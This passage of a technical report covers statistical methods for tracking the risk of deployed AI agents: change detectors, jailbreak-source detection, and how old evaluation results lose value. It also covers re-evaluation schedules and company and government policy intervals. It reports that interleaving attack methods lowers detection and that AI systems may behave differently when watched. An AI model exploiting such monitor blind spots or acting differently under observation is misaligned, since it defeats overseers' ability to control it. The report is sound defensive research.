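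*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a limit on the average number of tests before a false alarm still permits false alarms concentrated at the start. For example, a detector that raised a false alarm on the first test half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 tests, would average about 10,000 tests. The e-detector's condition rules this out. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, state that the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* tests is at most *m* divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000 and 200 tests a month, the chance in the first year is at most 2,400 / 10,000, or 24%.

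An operator who finds 24% too high can use a stricter version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This version takes longer to detect a change, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Saha and Ramdas also extend e-detectors to cases where the operator knows neither the normal rate nor the direction of the change, which would suit an agent that nobody measured at the start. Neither guarantee limits how long a real decline can go undetected.

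### Detecting an unfamiliar attack

A change detector can also monitor the attacks themselves. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect when a stream of jailbreak prompts starts to come from a method new to the defences. The paper discusses e-detectors as the closest earlier work but doesn't use one. An ordinary change detector would raise an alarm whenever attackers switched methods, even if the operator already knew both.

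The detector Persist-3 compares the model's internal response to each prompt with its responses to every known attack method. It averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and finds the known method that fits best. It raises an alarm if even the best fit is poor three times in a row. Its developers compared it with a cumulative detector that uses the Shiryaev–Roberts formula. They tested both on 11 attack methods and four models, leaving out one method at a time to serve as the unfamiliar attack.

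Persist-3 detected the unfamiliar method in 45.8% of streams, and the cumulative detector did so in 64.8%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. The cumulative detector probably does better because it can add up weak evidence over a long period, whereas Persist-3 uses only the last 12 prompts. Persist-3 rarely detected new methods that closely resembled a known one.

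The cumulative detector looks like an e-detector, but Qian and colleagues don't prove that it has the same guarantee. They set its threshold by trial on known attacks, which is risky because false alarms can become more common as streams get longer. In a follow-up with thresholds fixed for a stricter false-alarm limit, the cumulative detector raised false alarms in none of the streams of 40 prompts, 3.5% of streams of 200 and 14.8% of streams of 1,000. For Persist-3, the share rose from 0.05% to 1%. After calibration on short streams, CUSUM raised an alarm in 99.1% of test streams that only switched between known methods. Calibration on streams of the right length removed these false alarms, but CUSUM then detected no unfamiliar attacks. An operator who sets a threshold this way should calibrate it on streams as long as the deployment.

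Attackers can also hide a new method among old ones. Persist-3 detected 45% of the unfamiliar stretches when the stream alternated between known and unfamiliar methods every 12 prompts, and 8% when the stream alternated every three. The streams contained only attack prompts, so an operator would first have to pick out the attacks from ordinary traffic, where they are rare.

### Why serious harms are too rare to track

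An operator might prefer to skip all this and simply count serious harms. But if there are none, the count says surprisingly little. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of causing a harm. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and since ln(0.05) is about −3,

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 risky tasks without a harm, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. A year without a harm gives an upper bound of 3/12, or 0.25 harms a month, which is 25 times the example agent's estimated hazard of 0.01. Lowering the bound to that estimate would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a harm. Lowering it to the limit of one in ten million a year in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues would take about 30 million years of operation without an event.

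Operators can gather this evidence faster by pooling many agents, but the trials must be independent. If Qian and colleagues' 1,835 streams were independent, zero false alarms among them would give an upper bound of 0.16% on the false alarm rate. But the same prompts can appear in several streams, so they contain less evidence than 1,835 independent trials. When Qian and colleagues divided the same data differently and recalibrated the threshold, Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 10 of 2,425 streams, or 0.41%. Similarly, a thousand copies of an agent that share one model and one monitor provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

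The bound also applies only to the average rate over the past window. Suppose an agent had no chance of causing harm in its first 2,700 risky tasks and a 1% chance in each of the next 300. The average is 0.1%, and the chance of a clean record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record over all 3,000 tasks is therefore about as likely in this case, where the current rate is 1%, as it is with a constant rate of 0.1%.

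Detecting a change from harms alone would take far too long. Suppose the hazard doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 a month, and the operator runs a CUSUM on the monthly number of harms, with a threshold that keeps false alarms at least ten years apart on average. Each month would add about 0.004 nats of evidence, so detection would take roughly a century and about 25 serious harms. If the operator instead counted attempts, including blocked ones, and these doubled from one a month to two, detection would take about a year. With 200 seeded tests a month, the operator would detect a doubled miss rate in about two months.

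This is the practical reason for tracking each parameter separately, but some are hard to measure in use. A count of attempts leaves out those nobody notices. Rao and colleagues also report concern that AI systems may behave differently when they detect that someone is monitoring them. An operator can't measure the attack success rate on the live system without letting some attacks succeed, so that figure has to come from tests on an isolated copy.

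## Deciding how much an old evaluation result is still worth

Tests on an isolated copy measure the agent as it was on the day of the test. An operator who can't repeat them every week has to keep using results that are months old, and needs to know how much to widen their uncertainty ranges.

### Widening the interval

Suppose a monitor caught 950 of 1,000 test attacks, a miss rate of 5%. The uncertainty in that rate is easiest to calculate in the log-odds introduced earlier, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 5% becomes −2.94. The sampling variance of the log-odds is 1/50 + 1/950, or about 0.021, so the standard deviation is 0.145. Converting −2.94 ± 1.96 × 0.145 back to probabilities gives a 95% interval of 3.8% to 6.5%.

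Now suppose the true log-odds wander at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15 a month. A typical month would then take a miss rate of 5% to about 5.8% or 4.3%. The variances of independent monthly moves add up, so six months contribute 6 × 0.15² = 0.135. The total variance is

0.021 + 0.135 = 0.156,

and the interval becomes 2.4% to 10.2%. Nearly seven eighths of this variance comes from the result's age.

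The 0.15 figure is illustrative. If each of the four parameters in the hazard changed randomly and independently by about 0.15 a month, the log hazard would change by roughly 0.15 × √4 = 0.30 a month, as in the earlier random-walk example.

The expected miss rate rises only from about 5.0% to 5.3%, so an operator who tracks just the average would hardly notice that the result has aged. The ageing shows at the top of the interval, where the miss rate, and therefore the hazard, is now about twice the original estimate.

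### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of tests. With *n* fresh tests, the variance of the log-odds is 1/(n p(1 − p)). After *t* months of wandering with monthly standard deviation σ, it has grown by tσ². The effective sample size is the number of fresh tests with the same variance:

1/(n_eff p(1 − p)) = 1/(n p(1 − p)) + tσ²,

which rearranges to

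n_eff = n / (1 + n p(1 − p) t σ²).

In the example, this is 1,000 / (1 + 6.41), or about 135. The table gives the result for other ages and numbers of tests, with the same 5% miss rate and drift.

| Tests at the start | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 165 | 122 | 88 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 483 | 238 | 135 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 856 | 302 | 154 | 77 |
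| Unlimited | 936 | 312 | 156 | 78 |

Running 10,000 tests at launch instead of 1,000 adds only 19 effective tests after six months. A perfect measurement at launch would be worth no more than 1/(p(1 − p)tσ²), or 156 tests, by then, because the monitor may have changed since. A large set of tests also loses value faster than a small one. The 1,000 tests lose half their value in about 28 days, whereas 200 tests take nearly five months.

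An operator with a fixed testing budget therefore gets more from spreading the tests out over time. Running 1,200 tests at launch leaves the equivalent of 138 fresh ones after six months, while running 200 at the end of each month leaves the equivalent of about 540. But the operator then has no measurement on launch day, when somebody has to decide whether to deploy.

### Combining old and new results

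Suppose the operator runs 200 new tests after six months and the monitor misses 16, or 8%. A state-space model combines them with the old result by treating the true log-odds as a hidden quantity that moves a little each month and that each batch of tests measures with some error. The calculation, a simple Kalman filter, has two steps:

1. Age the old estimate. It stays at −2.94, and its variance rises from 0.021 to 0.156.
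2. Move the estimate towards the new result, −2.44, by the old variance's share of the total. The new result has a variance of 0.068, so the share is 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.068), or 70%.

The combined log-odds are −2.59, which corresponds to a miss rate of 6.9%. The 200 new tests get 70% of the weight, although there were five times as many old tests.

A power prior gives nearly the same answer more simply. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between zero and one, which for test counts means multiplying them by *a*. With *a* = 0.135, the old results count as 6.75 misses in 135 tests. Adding the 16 misses in 200 tests gives 22.75 misses in 335 tests, or 6.8%.

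| Method | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 1,200 tests equally | 5.5% | 4.3% to 6.9% |
| State-space model | 6.9% | 4.6% to 10.3% |
| Power prior with a weight of 0.135 | 6.8% | 4.5% to 10.0% |
| Use only the new tests | 8.0% | 5.0% to 12.7% |

The power prior is easier to explain, but its weight should depend on the number of old tests as well as their age. An operator who applied the same weight of 0.135 to 10,000 old tests would count them as 1,350 tests, but the drift leaves them worth only 154. Splitting the 10,000 into ten batches and discounting each separately also overcounts them, because the monitor's later drift affects all ten batches alike.

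The state-space model avoids this problem when tests are repeated. With 200 tests every month, it eventually gives the latest batch 37% of the weight and the running estimate 63%. The operator's certainty then levels off at the equivalent of about 540 fresh tests, however long the record becomes.

If risk changes along a known curve, old results need no discount. Wilson and colleagues simulate 25 tests of a component at each of eight ages from 0 to 20 years. One test fails at age 4, two at age 15 and six at age 20. Pooling all 200 tests gives a failure rate of 4.5%, although 24% of the oldest components failed. A model in which the log-odds of failure change steadily with age can use every test at full weight, because it accounts for the lower failure rate of younger components. The accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the assumed curve matches the real one.

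Wilson and colleagues also show that measuring gradual wear as well as failure gives more information from each test. In another simulation, only four of 80 items had failed, but yearly measurements of wear made the forecast much more precise than the failure times alone would have. Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score, and an operator could track these scores as a similar measure of wear. If the average score on a fixed set of attacks falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the monitor may be getting worse even if it has not missed any of the attacks yet.

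### Where the drift rate comes from

Small changes in σ change all these results a lot. The table shows how much the 1,000 tests are still worth after six months.

| Monthly drift in log-odds | 95% interval for the miss rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 3.2% to 7.7% | 384 |
| 0.15 | 2.4% to 10.2% | 135 |
| 0.30 | 1.2% to 18.6% | 38 |

Doubling σ has the same effect as making the result four times as old, because the added variance is tσ².

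Past deployments of similar monitors would be the best source for σ, but few figures exist. In 2021, Hong and colleagues described analyses of AI reliability data as sparse. The closest measured case is a jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months, during which its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Even if the true starting rate was 1%, the log-odds rose by 1.75. A random walk would typically move that far in nine months if its monthly standard deviation were 1.75 / √9, or 0.58. At that rate, the 1,000 tests would be worth about ten after six months. The 0.58 figure comes from a single detector whose performance mostly moved in one direction, so it suggests that 0.15 may be far too low but isn't reliable enough to use in its place.

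An operator can also estimate σ by testing the same monitor repeatedly, but monthly batches are a poor way to do it. With 200 tests a month, sampling error adds more than nine times as much variance as drift does to the difference between consecutive months. With 1,000 tests at launch and 1,000 more six months later, drift adds about three times as much variance as sampling error. If the miss rate rose from 5% to 8% over that time, the estimate of σ would be 0.19. But one pair of measurements barely limits how large σ could be, so the operator would need to pool pairs from several monitors. Ten pairs would narrow σ to between about 0.7 and 1.75 times its estimate, if the monitors drift alike.

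Without such data, the evaluator has to rely on expert judgement. Few people can give a standard deviation in log-odds, but an engineer can say where a 5% miss rate might be in six months. If the answer is "almost certainly between 3% and 8%", and the evaluator treats that as a 95% range, its width in log-odds is 1.03 and

σ = 1.03 / (2 × 1.96 × √6) ≈ 0.11.

People are often too sure of such ranges, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with σ doubled and check whether the decision to keep the agent running would change.

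### Why smooth discounting fails after a step

In the earlier example, a software update partly disconnects the monitor and raises the miss rate from 5% to 50%. If this happens unnoticed in month three, the aged estimate in month six still has an interval of 2.4% to 10.2%. The interval has widened with age, but it is still far below the true rate of 50%.

New tests don't fully correct the estimate if the operator combines them with the old ones. Suppose the monitor misses 100 of 200 new tests. The new tests alone give a miss rate of 50%, but the state-space model gives 42%, with an interval of 36% to 48%, and the power prior gives 32%. The old results should have no weight after any step change.

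The operator can spot this by comparing the new result with the forecast before combining them. Here they are seven standard deviations apart, even after allowing for drift and sampling error. An operator who tests more often can use a change detector such as CUSUM for the same purpose.

Choosing a larger σ to cover possible steps wastes test evidence. For the six-month interval to reach 50%, σ would have to be 0.61, and the 1,000 tests would then be worth only about nine even if no step had occurred. It is better to describe the cases with and without a step separately. At the earlier 5% monthly chance of a disconnection, there is a 26% chance that one has happened by month six. The expected miss rate is then about 17%, but the actual rate is probably near either 5% or 50%.

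A sudden change in one factor does not necessarily invalidate the evidence about the others. If the update changed only the monitor's coverage, the operator can keep the old detection measurements and remeasure coverage, but only if the original evaluation recorded the two separately.

### Is a model of change worth the extra uncertainty?

Estimating a drift rate or trend from scarce data can do more harm than good. Hydrologists have argued about this at length, because engineers design dams and drains from short records of past floods. According to USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*, a primary assumption of the standard US method is stationarity, which means that the mean, variance and skew of peak flows do not change over time. A stationary river can still have wet and dry years, as long as their probabilities stay the same.

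In 2008 Milly and colleagues declared that "stationarity is dead", because climate change was altering the water cycle. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that using a model of change must be justified. If the model describes the change correctly, it reduces bias, but its extra parameters increase the variance of the estimates. If it relies on unreliable projections, both bias and variance increase.

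The trade-off is easy to see in the earlier example of a monitor that misses 10 of 200 tests at launch and 14 of 200 six months later. Here are four ways to forecast its miss rate in month 12:

| Forecast | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pool both sets and assume no change | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Extend the trend in log-odds | 9.7% | 3.0% to 27.5% |
| Hold the latest value | 7.0% | 4.2% to 11.5% |
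| Hold the latest value and widen it by 0.15 a month | 7.0% | 3.0% to 15.6% |

In the drifting example, the true rate in month 12 is 10.3%. The pooled interval excludes it, and the trend's interval is almost too wide to use. But if the rate had stayed constant, the pooled forecast would have been the best of the four. Two batches of 200 tests aren't enough to tell which case applies.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also object on grounds of definition. They accept a nonstationary model only when someone can describe the change as a definite function of time, for example from records of how much of a river basin has been built over. They treat unpredictable change as part of a stationary process. If a measurement varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 3, and the mean is redrawn at random each time with a standard deviation of 4, the process is stationary, with a constant standard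 deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) recommend asking whether the change can be predicted in deterministic terms before using the word "nonstationary".

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, re-examined three published analyses of US rivers and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They concluded that when analysts infer a trend's form from the data alone, the choice of form adds uncertainty, and the nonstationary model may offer no practical gain. A wrong form can also produce physically inconsistent results. When the data are the only basis for the form, they prefer a stationary model with a full account of its uncertainty, including persistence, the tendency of high values to follow high values.

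Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, agree that extra parameters increase the variance, but question whether that justifies ignoring the uncertainty that climate change introduces. They have physical grounds to expect a growing trend even where the records are too noisy to show it, so insisting on statistical proof risks missing a real change. They also point out that some critics recommend keeping a stationary model but allowing more uncertainty about the future, even though a variance that grows with time is itself a form of nonstationarity.

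By this reasoning, widening the interval around an evaluation result as it ages uses a nonstationary model, although that model predicts no direction of change. A stationary model with persistence also widens the interval at first, but then stops. Suppose the monitor's log-odds still move by 0.15 in a typical month but tend to return to a normal level of 5%, so that their long-run standard deviation is 0.4. After six months, the interval would be 2.7% to 9.0%, compared with 2.4% to 10.2% under the random walk. After two years, it would be 2.4% to 10.2%, compared with 1.2% to 18.6%. The choice of model therefore makes little difference for a result a few months old.

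*Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* provides the best evidence on which approach predicts well. It fitted models to the first half of 1,250 US river records and tested them on the second half. Overall, the stationary model did best, and extending a fitted trend rarely did. But where people had physically changed the river basin, an "updated stationary" model clearly did best. This model uses the trend to estimate conditions at the end of the first half, then holds them constant.

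Official practice may be moving the same way. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is replacing its national rainfall atlas with one that no longer assumes that rainfall statistics stay constant over time. Its information page describes one volume of current estimates and another of projections, but according to slides from NOAA (2025), the full release will contain only the current estimates.

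### Which arguments apply to AI agents

The warning about extra parameters applies most strongly to quantities that an operator rarely observes. At one attempt a month, a year's record contains about 12 attempts, as many data points as a river gauge's annual peaks provide in 12 years, so fitting a trend to the attempt rate is unwise. Unlike a hydrologist, who has to wait for floods, an operator can run hundreds of seeded tests a month, so the warning is weaker for the catch rate.

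Requiring a definite mechanism also helps the evaluator decide which parameters should have a trend. Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, say that nonstationary methods are valuable mainly when change has a plausible and predictable cause. A company's plan to give its agent to another 500 employees is such a cause, so the evaluator can reasonably add a trend to the opportunity count. Nobody has a comparable schedule for attackers' discoveries, so for the attack success rate it makes more sense to keep the latest value and widen the range.

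A stationary model with persistence is harder to justify for a new agent. It assumes that the parameter returns to a normal level, and a few months of data can't establish one. Attackers who learn also have no reason to go back to their old methods. Milly and colleagues' point about undetected trends applies here too. There are good grounds to expect an unmaintained monitor to get worse, so finding no significant decline in a few hundred tests is weak evidence that it hasn't. But these grounds are much less rigorous than the physics of a warming atmosphere, and they don't show how fast the monitor gets worse.

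The updated stationary model is therefore a sensible default for most of an agent's parameters, with an uncertainty range that widens until the next measurement. The flood results support this choice only by analogy, because river records span decades and floods involve no opponents.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who can't defend any model of drift can instead calculate a worst case with conservative Bayesian inference, the method Littlewood and colleagues used to get worst-case failure rates for a replaced system. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is before testing. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* argues that assessors can usually justify only a much more limited claim, such as 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

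Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to find the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate after accounting for the test results. If even that estimate is acceptable, the evaluator doesn't need to know which prior is right.

Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that an agent itself tries something harmful in at most 1 in 10,000 risky tasks, and wants to claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with claims of this kind. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but tests are least likely to expose it. After 1,000 tests without a harmful attempt, the confidence in the claim is at least

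(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%,

where 0.905 and 0.368 are the chances of passing all the tests at the two rates. After 3,000 tests it is 99.3%. Without the prior belief, the 3/n rule would require about 3,000 tests for a 95% bound, so the evaluator needs good evidence for the 90%.

This calculation assumes that the rate is constant and the test outcomes are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which small departures from that assumption had a significant effect. To apply the calculation to an old evaluation, the evaluator has to add an allowance for age. If the evaluator is 95% confident that the rate has not risen since the 3,000 tests, the 0.7% doubt from the calculation and the 5% doubt about a rise add up to at most 5.7%. The confidence that today's rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is therefore at least 94.3%. This bound holds whether the rate changes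 suddenly or gradually, but more tests at the start could never raise it above 95%.

A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. If the evaluator instead wants to know the chance that the next 1,000 risky tasks pass without a harmful attempt, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% at a rate of about 8 harmful attempts in 10,000 tasks. A much worse agent would probably have failed the first 1,000 tests, and a better one would be less likely to make a harmful attempt in the next 1,000 tasks. The chance that the next 1,000 tasks are all clean is at least 88%.

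The method can fail to give a useful bound when the tests include failures. Suppose an evaluator says only that a monitor's miss rate is 90% likely to be below 7%. One prior that fits this puts the whole 90% at a miss rate of exactly zero. A single miss rules out zero, so all the probability moves to the other 10%, where the miss rate is at least 7% and could be almost 100%. To get a useful bound, the evaluator would also have to say how unlikely very low miss rates are. Worst-case bounds are therefore better suited to harmful acts that have never occurred in testing than to a monitor with 50 recorded misses. For the monitor, the evaluator can widen the interval directly.

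## Forecasting the remaining risk and setting dates for re-evaluation

The operator has to make decisions about the hazard over all the remaining months. The hazard is the product of four parameters, and a widened interval describes only one of them. A Monte Carlo simulation can combine all four by drawing several thousand possible futures at random and calculating the risk in each one.

### Simulating the remaining months

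1. Draw a starting value for each parameter from its current range. For the monitor tested six months ago, that means a miss rate mostly between 2.4% and 10.2%.
2. Draw a path for each parameter. If there is a good reason to expect a trend, draw a growth rate, then add random monthly movement.
3. Draw dates for events that may cause a jump, such as a model update that could slip by a month or a software fault that could disconnect the monitor. Draw the size of each jump too.
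4. Multiply the four parameters within each month and add up the months. This gives the path's expected number of harms, which the exponential formula converts into a cumulative risk.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. Report the mean risk and an upper percentile, such as the 95th, which 500 of the paths exceed.
6. Run the simulation again with one parameter at a time held at its starting value, to see which of them matter most.

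The growth rate in step 2 has to stay the same throughout a path. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to grow by 5% a month all year or by 29% a month all year. If the program redraws the rate every month, high and low months mostly cancel out, and average monthly growth falls between 11% and 23% in 96% of paths. The simulation would then almost never show a full year of 29% monthly growth, even though that has a 50% chance of happening.

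The mean is the forecast of the cumulative risk. The 95th percentile shows how high the estimate would be if better measurements later turned out to be unfavorable. An operator needs the mean to decide whether to run the agent and the percentile to decide how soon to check again.

The parameter that adds most to the risk may not be the one that adds most to the uncertainty. In the drifting example, holding the workload constant cut the annual risk from 32.5% to 19.4%, more than holding any other parameter constant. But a company with a firm hiring plan may know its future workload quite well and have little idea how fast its monitor is getting worse. Testing the monitor would then narrow the company's forecast the most, even though limiting the work would reduce its risk the most.

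### Why drifts must be drawn together

A more capable model can raise the workload and the miss rate together, as described earlier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company adopts one at the start of the year. If it does, opportunities grow by 14% a month instead of 2%, and the miss rate grows by 12% a month instead of staying constant. The attack success rate grows by 3% a month in either case, and the attempt rate doesn't change. On average, opportunities then grow by 8% a month, the miss rate by 6% and the attack success rate by 3%, the same as in the drifting example.

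| How the simulation draws the workload and the miss rate | Monthly growth of the hazard | Mean expected harms | Mean risk | Chance that the year's risk exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5%, 17% or 29% (chances ¼, ½, ¼) | 0.51 | 36.6% | 25% |
| Together | 5% or 29% (chances ½, ½) | 0.62 | 40.7% | 50% |
| In opposite directions | Always 17% | 0.39 | 32.5% | 0% |

Independent draws are wrong here because half of the paths combine the workload of a company that adopted the model with the monitor of a company that didn't, or the reverse. The mean risk changes by only four points, but the chance of a very bad year doubles. The last row would suit a company that improves its monitor whenever it expands the agent's work.

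The simplest way to get this right is to sample the cause first. The program samples whether and when the new model arrives, then samples every parameter's path given that result.

For random movements with no identifiable cause, the evaluator can specify a correlation between the parameters. The earlier monthly standard deviation of 0.30 for the log hazard assumed that the four parameters move independently. A correlation of 0.8 between the workload and the miss rate raises the standard deviation to 0.355, and the 95th percentile of the hazard after a year rises from 0.055 to 0.076 a month. If all four parameters always moved together, that percentile would be about 0.31 a month. There is rarely enough data to estimate such correlations, so the evaluator should try several values.

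### Turning the forecast into an expiry date

An expiry condition needs a limit, and a simple one is twice the hazard on which the operator based its approval. The example agent started at 0.01 serious harms a month, so its estimate expires when the hazard could plausibly be 0.02. With steady growth of 17% a month, this takes

ln(2) / 0.17 = 4.1 months.

If the hazard starts at 0.01 and has no trend, but its logarithm follows a random walk with a monthly standard deviation of 0.3, its 95th percentile after *t* months is 0.01 × exp(1.645 × 0.3 × √t). That percentile reaches 0.02, twice the starting hazard, after about two months.

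| Assumption | Time until the limit |
|---|---|
| 17% growth, no wandering | 4.1 months |
| Wandering of 0.3 a month, no trend | 2.0 months |
| The same wandering, and a miss rate that comes from only 200 tests | 0.9 months |
| 17% growth and wandering, with an exact starting value | 1.1 months |

The first row gives the time until the hazard itself doubles, and the other rows give the time until its 95th percentile is double the original estimate.

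The limit should stay tied to the original approval. If each re-evaluation resets it to twice the latest measurement, the operator could accept 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.08 harms a month in just over a year without exceeding a limit.

An operator can also limit expected harm for the whole year. If the approval allowed for 0.12 expected harms, the drifting agent reaches that total in 6.5 months, by which time its hazard has tripled. It makes sense to combine the yearly limit with a hazard limit, because the yearly total may be reached only well after the hazard has risen, and a hazard limit alone doesn't account for the risk the agent has already run.

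The operator has to start the new evaluation early enough to finish before the old one expires. If the evaluation takes six weeks (1.4 months) and the limit is 4.1 months away, it has to begin by month 2.7. In the last row of the table, the evaluation takes longer than the estimate lasts, so no schedule can keep the estimate valid. The operator would have to make the agent more predictable, for example by freezing its model and permissions, or run short tests every few weeks on the parameter that changes fastest.

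### Events that end an estimate early

An expiry date protects against slow changes, but an event can make the estimate useless the day after it is made. An agent approved on 1 January might have an estimate that expires on 1 March, or immediately if any of the following happens. The costs are for the example agent, which does 100,000 tasks a month.

| Event | What is now out of date | First response | Cost of the response |
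|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Attempt rate, attack success rate and detection | Keep the old model until tests of the new one are finished | Perhaps two weeks without the new model |
| New permission, such as paying 3,000 invoices a month | Opportunity count and attack success rate | Withhold the permission until someone has recounted the risky tasks in last month's log | Staff pay about 100 invoices a day themselves |
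| Coverage gap | Catch rate, possibly for past months too | Stop the agent's work where the monitor can't see it | If this is 40% of the work, about 1,300 tasks a day have to wait |
| Alarm from a change detector | The parameter that the detector tracks | Run a fresh batch of tests and look for recent changes | A few days of staff time, sometimes for a false alarm |

The expiry condition should also cover credible reports from outside the company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They had used the models, including Mythos Preview, for work outside their assignments, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Any of the detectors described earlier could have missed this.

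Pausing the agent completely is the most expensive response. If the hazard is 0.02 serious harms a month and still growing by 17%, a six-week pause avoids about 0.03 expected harms. If a serious harm would cost $10 million, the pause is worth about $300,000, and an operator who would lose more than that by pausing should look for a cheaper restriction. This calculation only works for harms that can be given a dollar value, which excludes catastrophes.

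Delay can also put developers behind their competitors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US AI companies are often only a few months apart. A company under the same pressure has a strong reason to keep relying on an old risk estimate, although Anthropic's delay came before training and did not involve an expired estimate.

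### If the new evaluation is late

The operator should decide in advance what happens if the re-evaluation date passes without a result. The best fallback is a restriction whose effect is known without further tests. Lowering the opportunity count usually qualifies, because the operator can confirm the change from the agent's logs within a day.

In the drifting example, the hazard reaches 0.02 after 4.1 months, when the agent has about 1,390 opportunities a month. If the operator then removes permissions that account for half of these opportunities and freezes the remaining permissions, the hazard returns to 0.01. It then grows by 9% a month, because only the attack success rate and the miss rate are still rising, and reaches 0.02 again after another 7.7 months. This will take less time if attackers move to the remaining tasks, and more if the operator removes the riskiest permissions first.

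Other fallbacks are less certain to work. Asking people to approve every payment might help, but people often approve dangerous actions. Going back to the previous model undoes only the changes the new model caused. The attackers have still had four more months to learn, and the risk estimate for the old model may have expired too.

Another option is to move the deadline. In 2024, one round of Anthropic's evaluations finished three days after its three-month interval ended. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company used the extra time to get better results, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. At 17% growth, the three-day delay would raise the hazard by less than 2%. But with the longer interval, the hazard would grow 2.8-fold between evaluations instead of 1.7-fold.

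Anthropic's argument for the change was reasonable, because a rushed test that fails to bring out what a model can do gives a recent but wrong result. An operator can avoid most of the conflict between recent and accurate results by running quick tests of the monitor every month and a full evaluation less often.

### Intervals in company policy

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The public assessment can therefore be seven months old by the time the next report appears. In the running example, the hazard would have grown 3.3-fold in that time.

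The 30-day lag is new. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) required a report to cover all models publicly deployed at the time of publication. Anthropic added the lag so that it could write more thorough reports without having to include very recent developments at short notice. The August report covers events up to 15 July, and thezvi comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

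Outside reviews add further delay. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

Anthropic also has to publish an analysis between reports in two cases:

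- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days, counted from that determination and not from the day staff started to use the model.

Both triggers concern new models. If Anthropic's safeguards come to differ from those a report described, the policy requires the company to track and report noteworthy changes, but generally in the next report. In August, the public learned from such a report that Anthropic had revised its February rating. The company had closed the gap in its classifiers' coverage about four months earlier. If the rating had carried an expiry condition with a coverage trigger, it would have lapsed on the day Anthropic found the gap.

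Anthropic has sometimes done more than its triggers require. Its assessment of Mythos Preview, published between the two reports, has a section on observations that could change the assessment's conclusion. The company's 2024 policy also defined one of its reassessment intervals as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms). An interval defined this way shortens automatically when development speeds up.

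ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. If that is right, Anthropic now does about as much model development in six months as it previously did in a year. The finding is about development speed, so it doesn't show that the risk from deployed agents is growing twice as fast.

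Evidence from deployment can get stronger with time. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By the 3/n rule described earlier, though, a few weeks without an incident can rule out only frequent and visible misbehaviour.

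### Intervals in European and Californian rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a report on each of those models. In it, they must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to an expiry condition, but developers don't have to give numbers or a date.

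California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally.

| | Regular interval | What requires an earlier update | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | At release for a public model, 30 days for an internal one |
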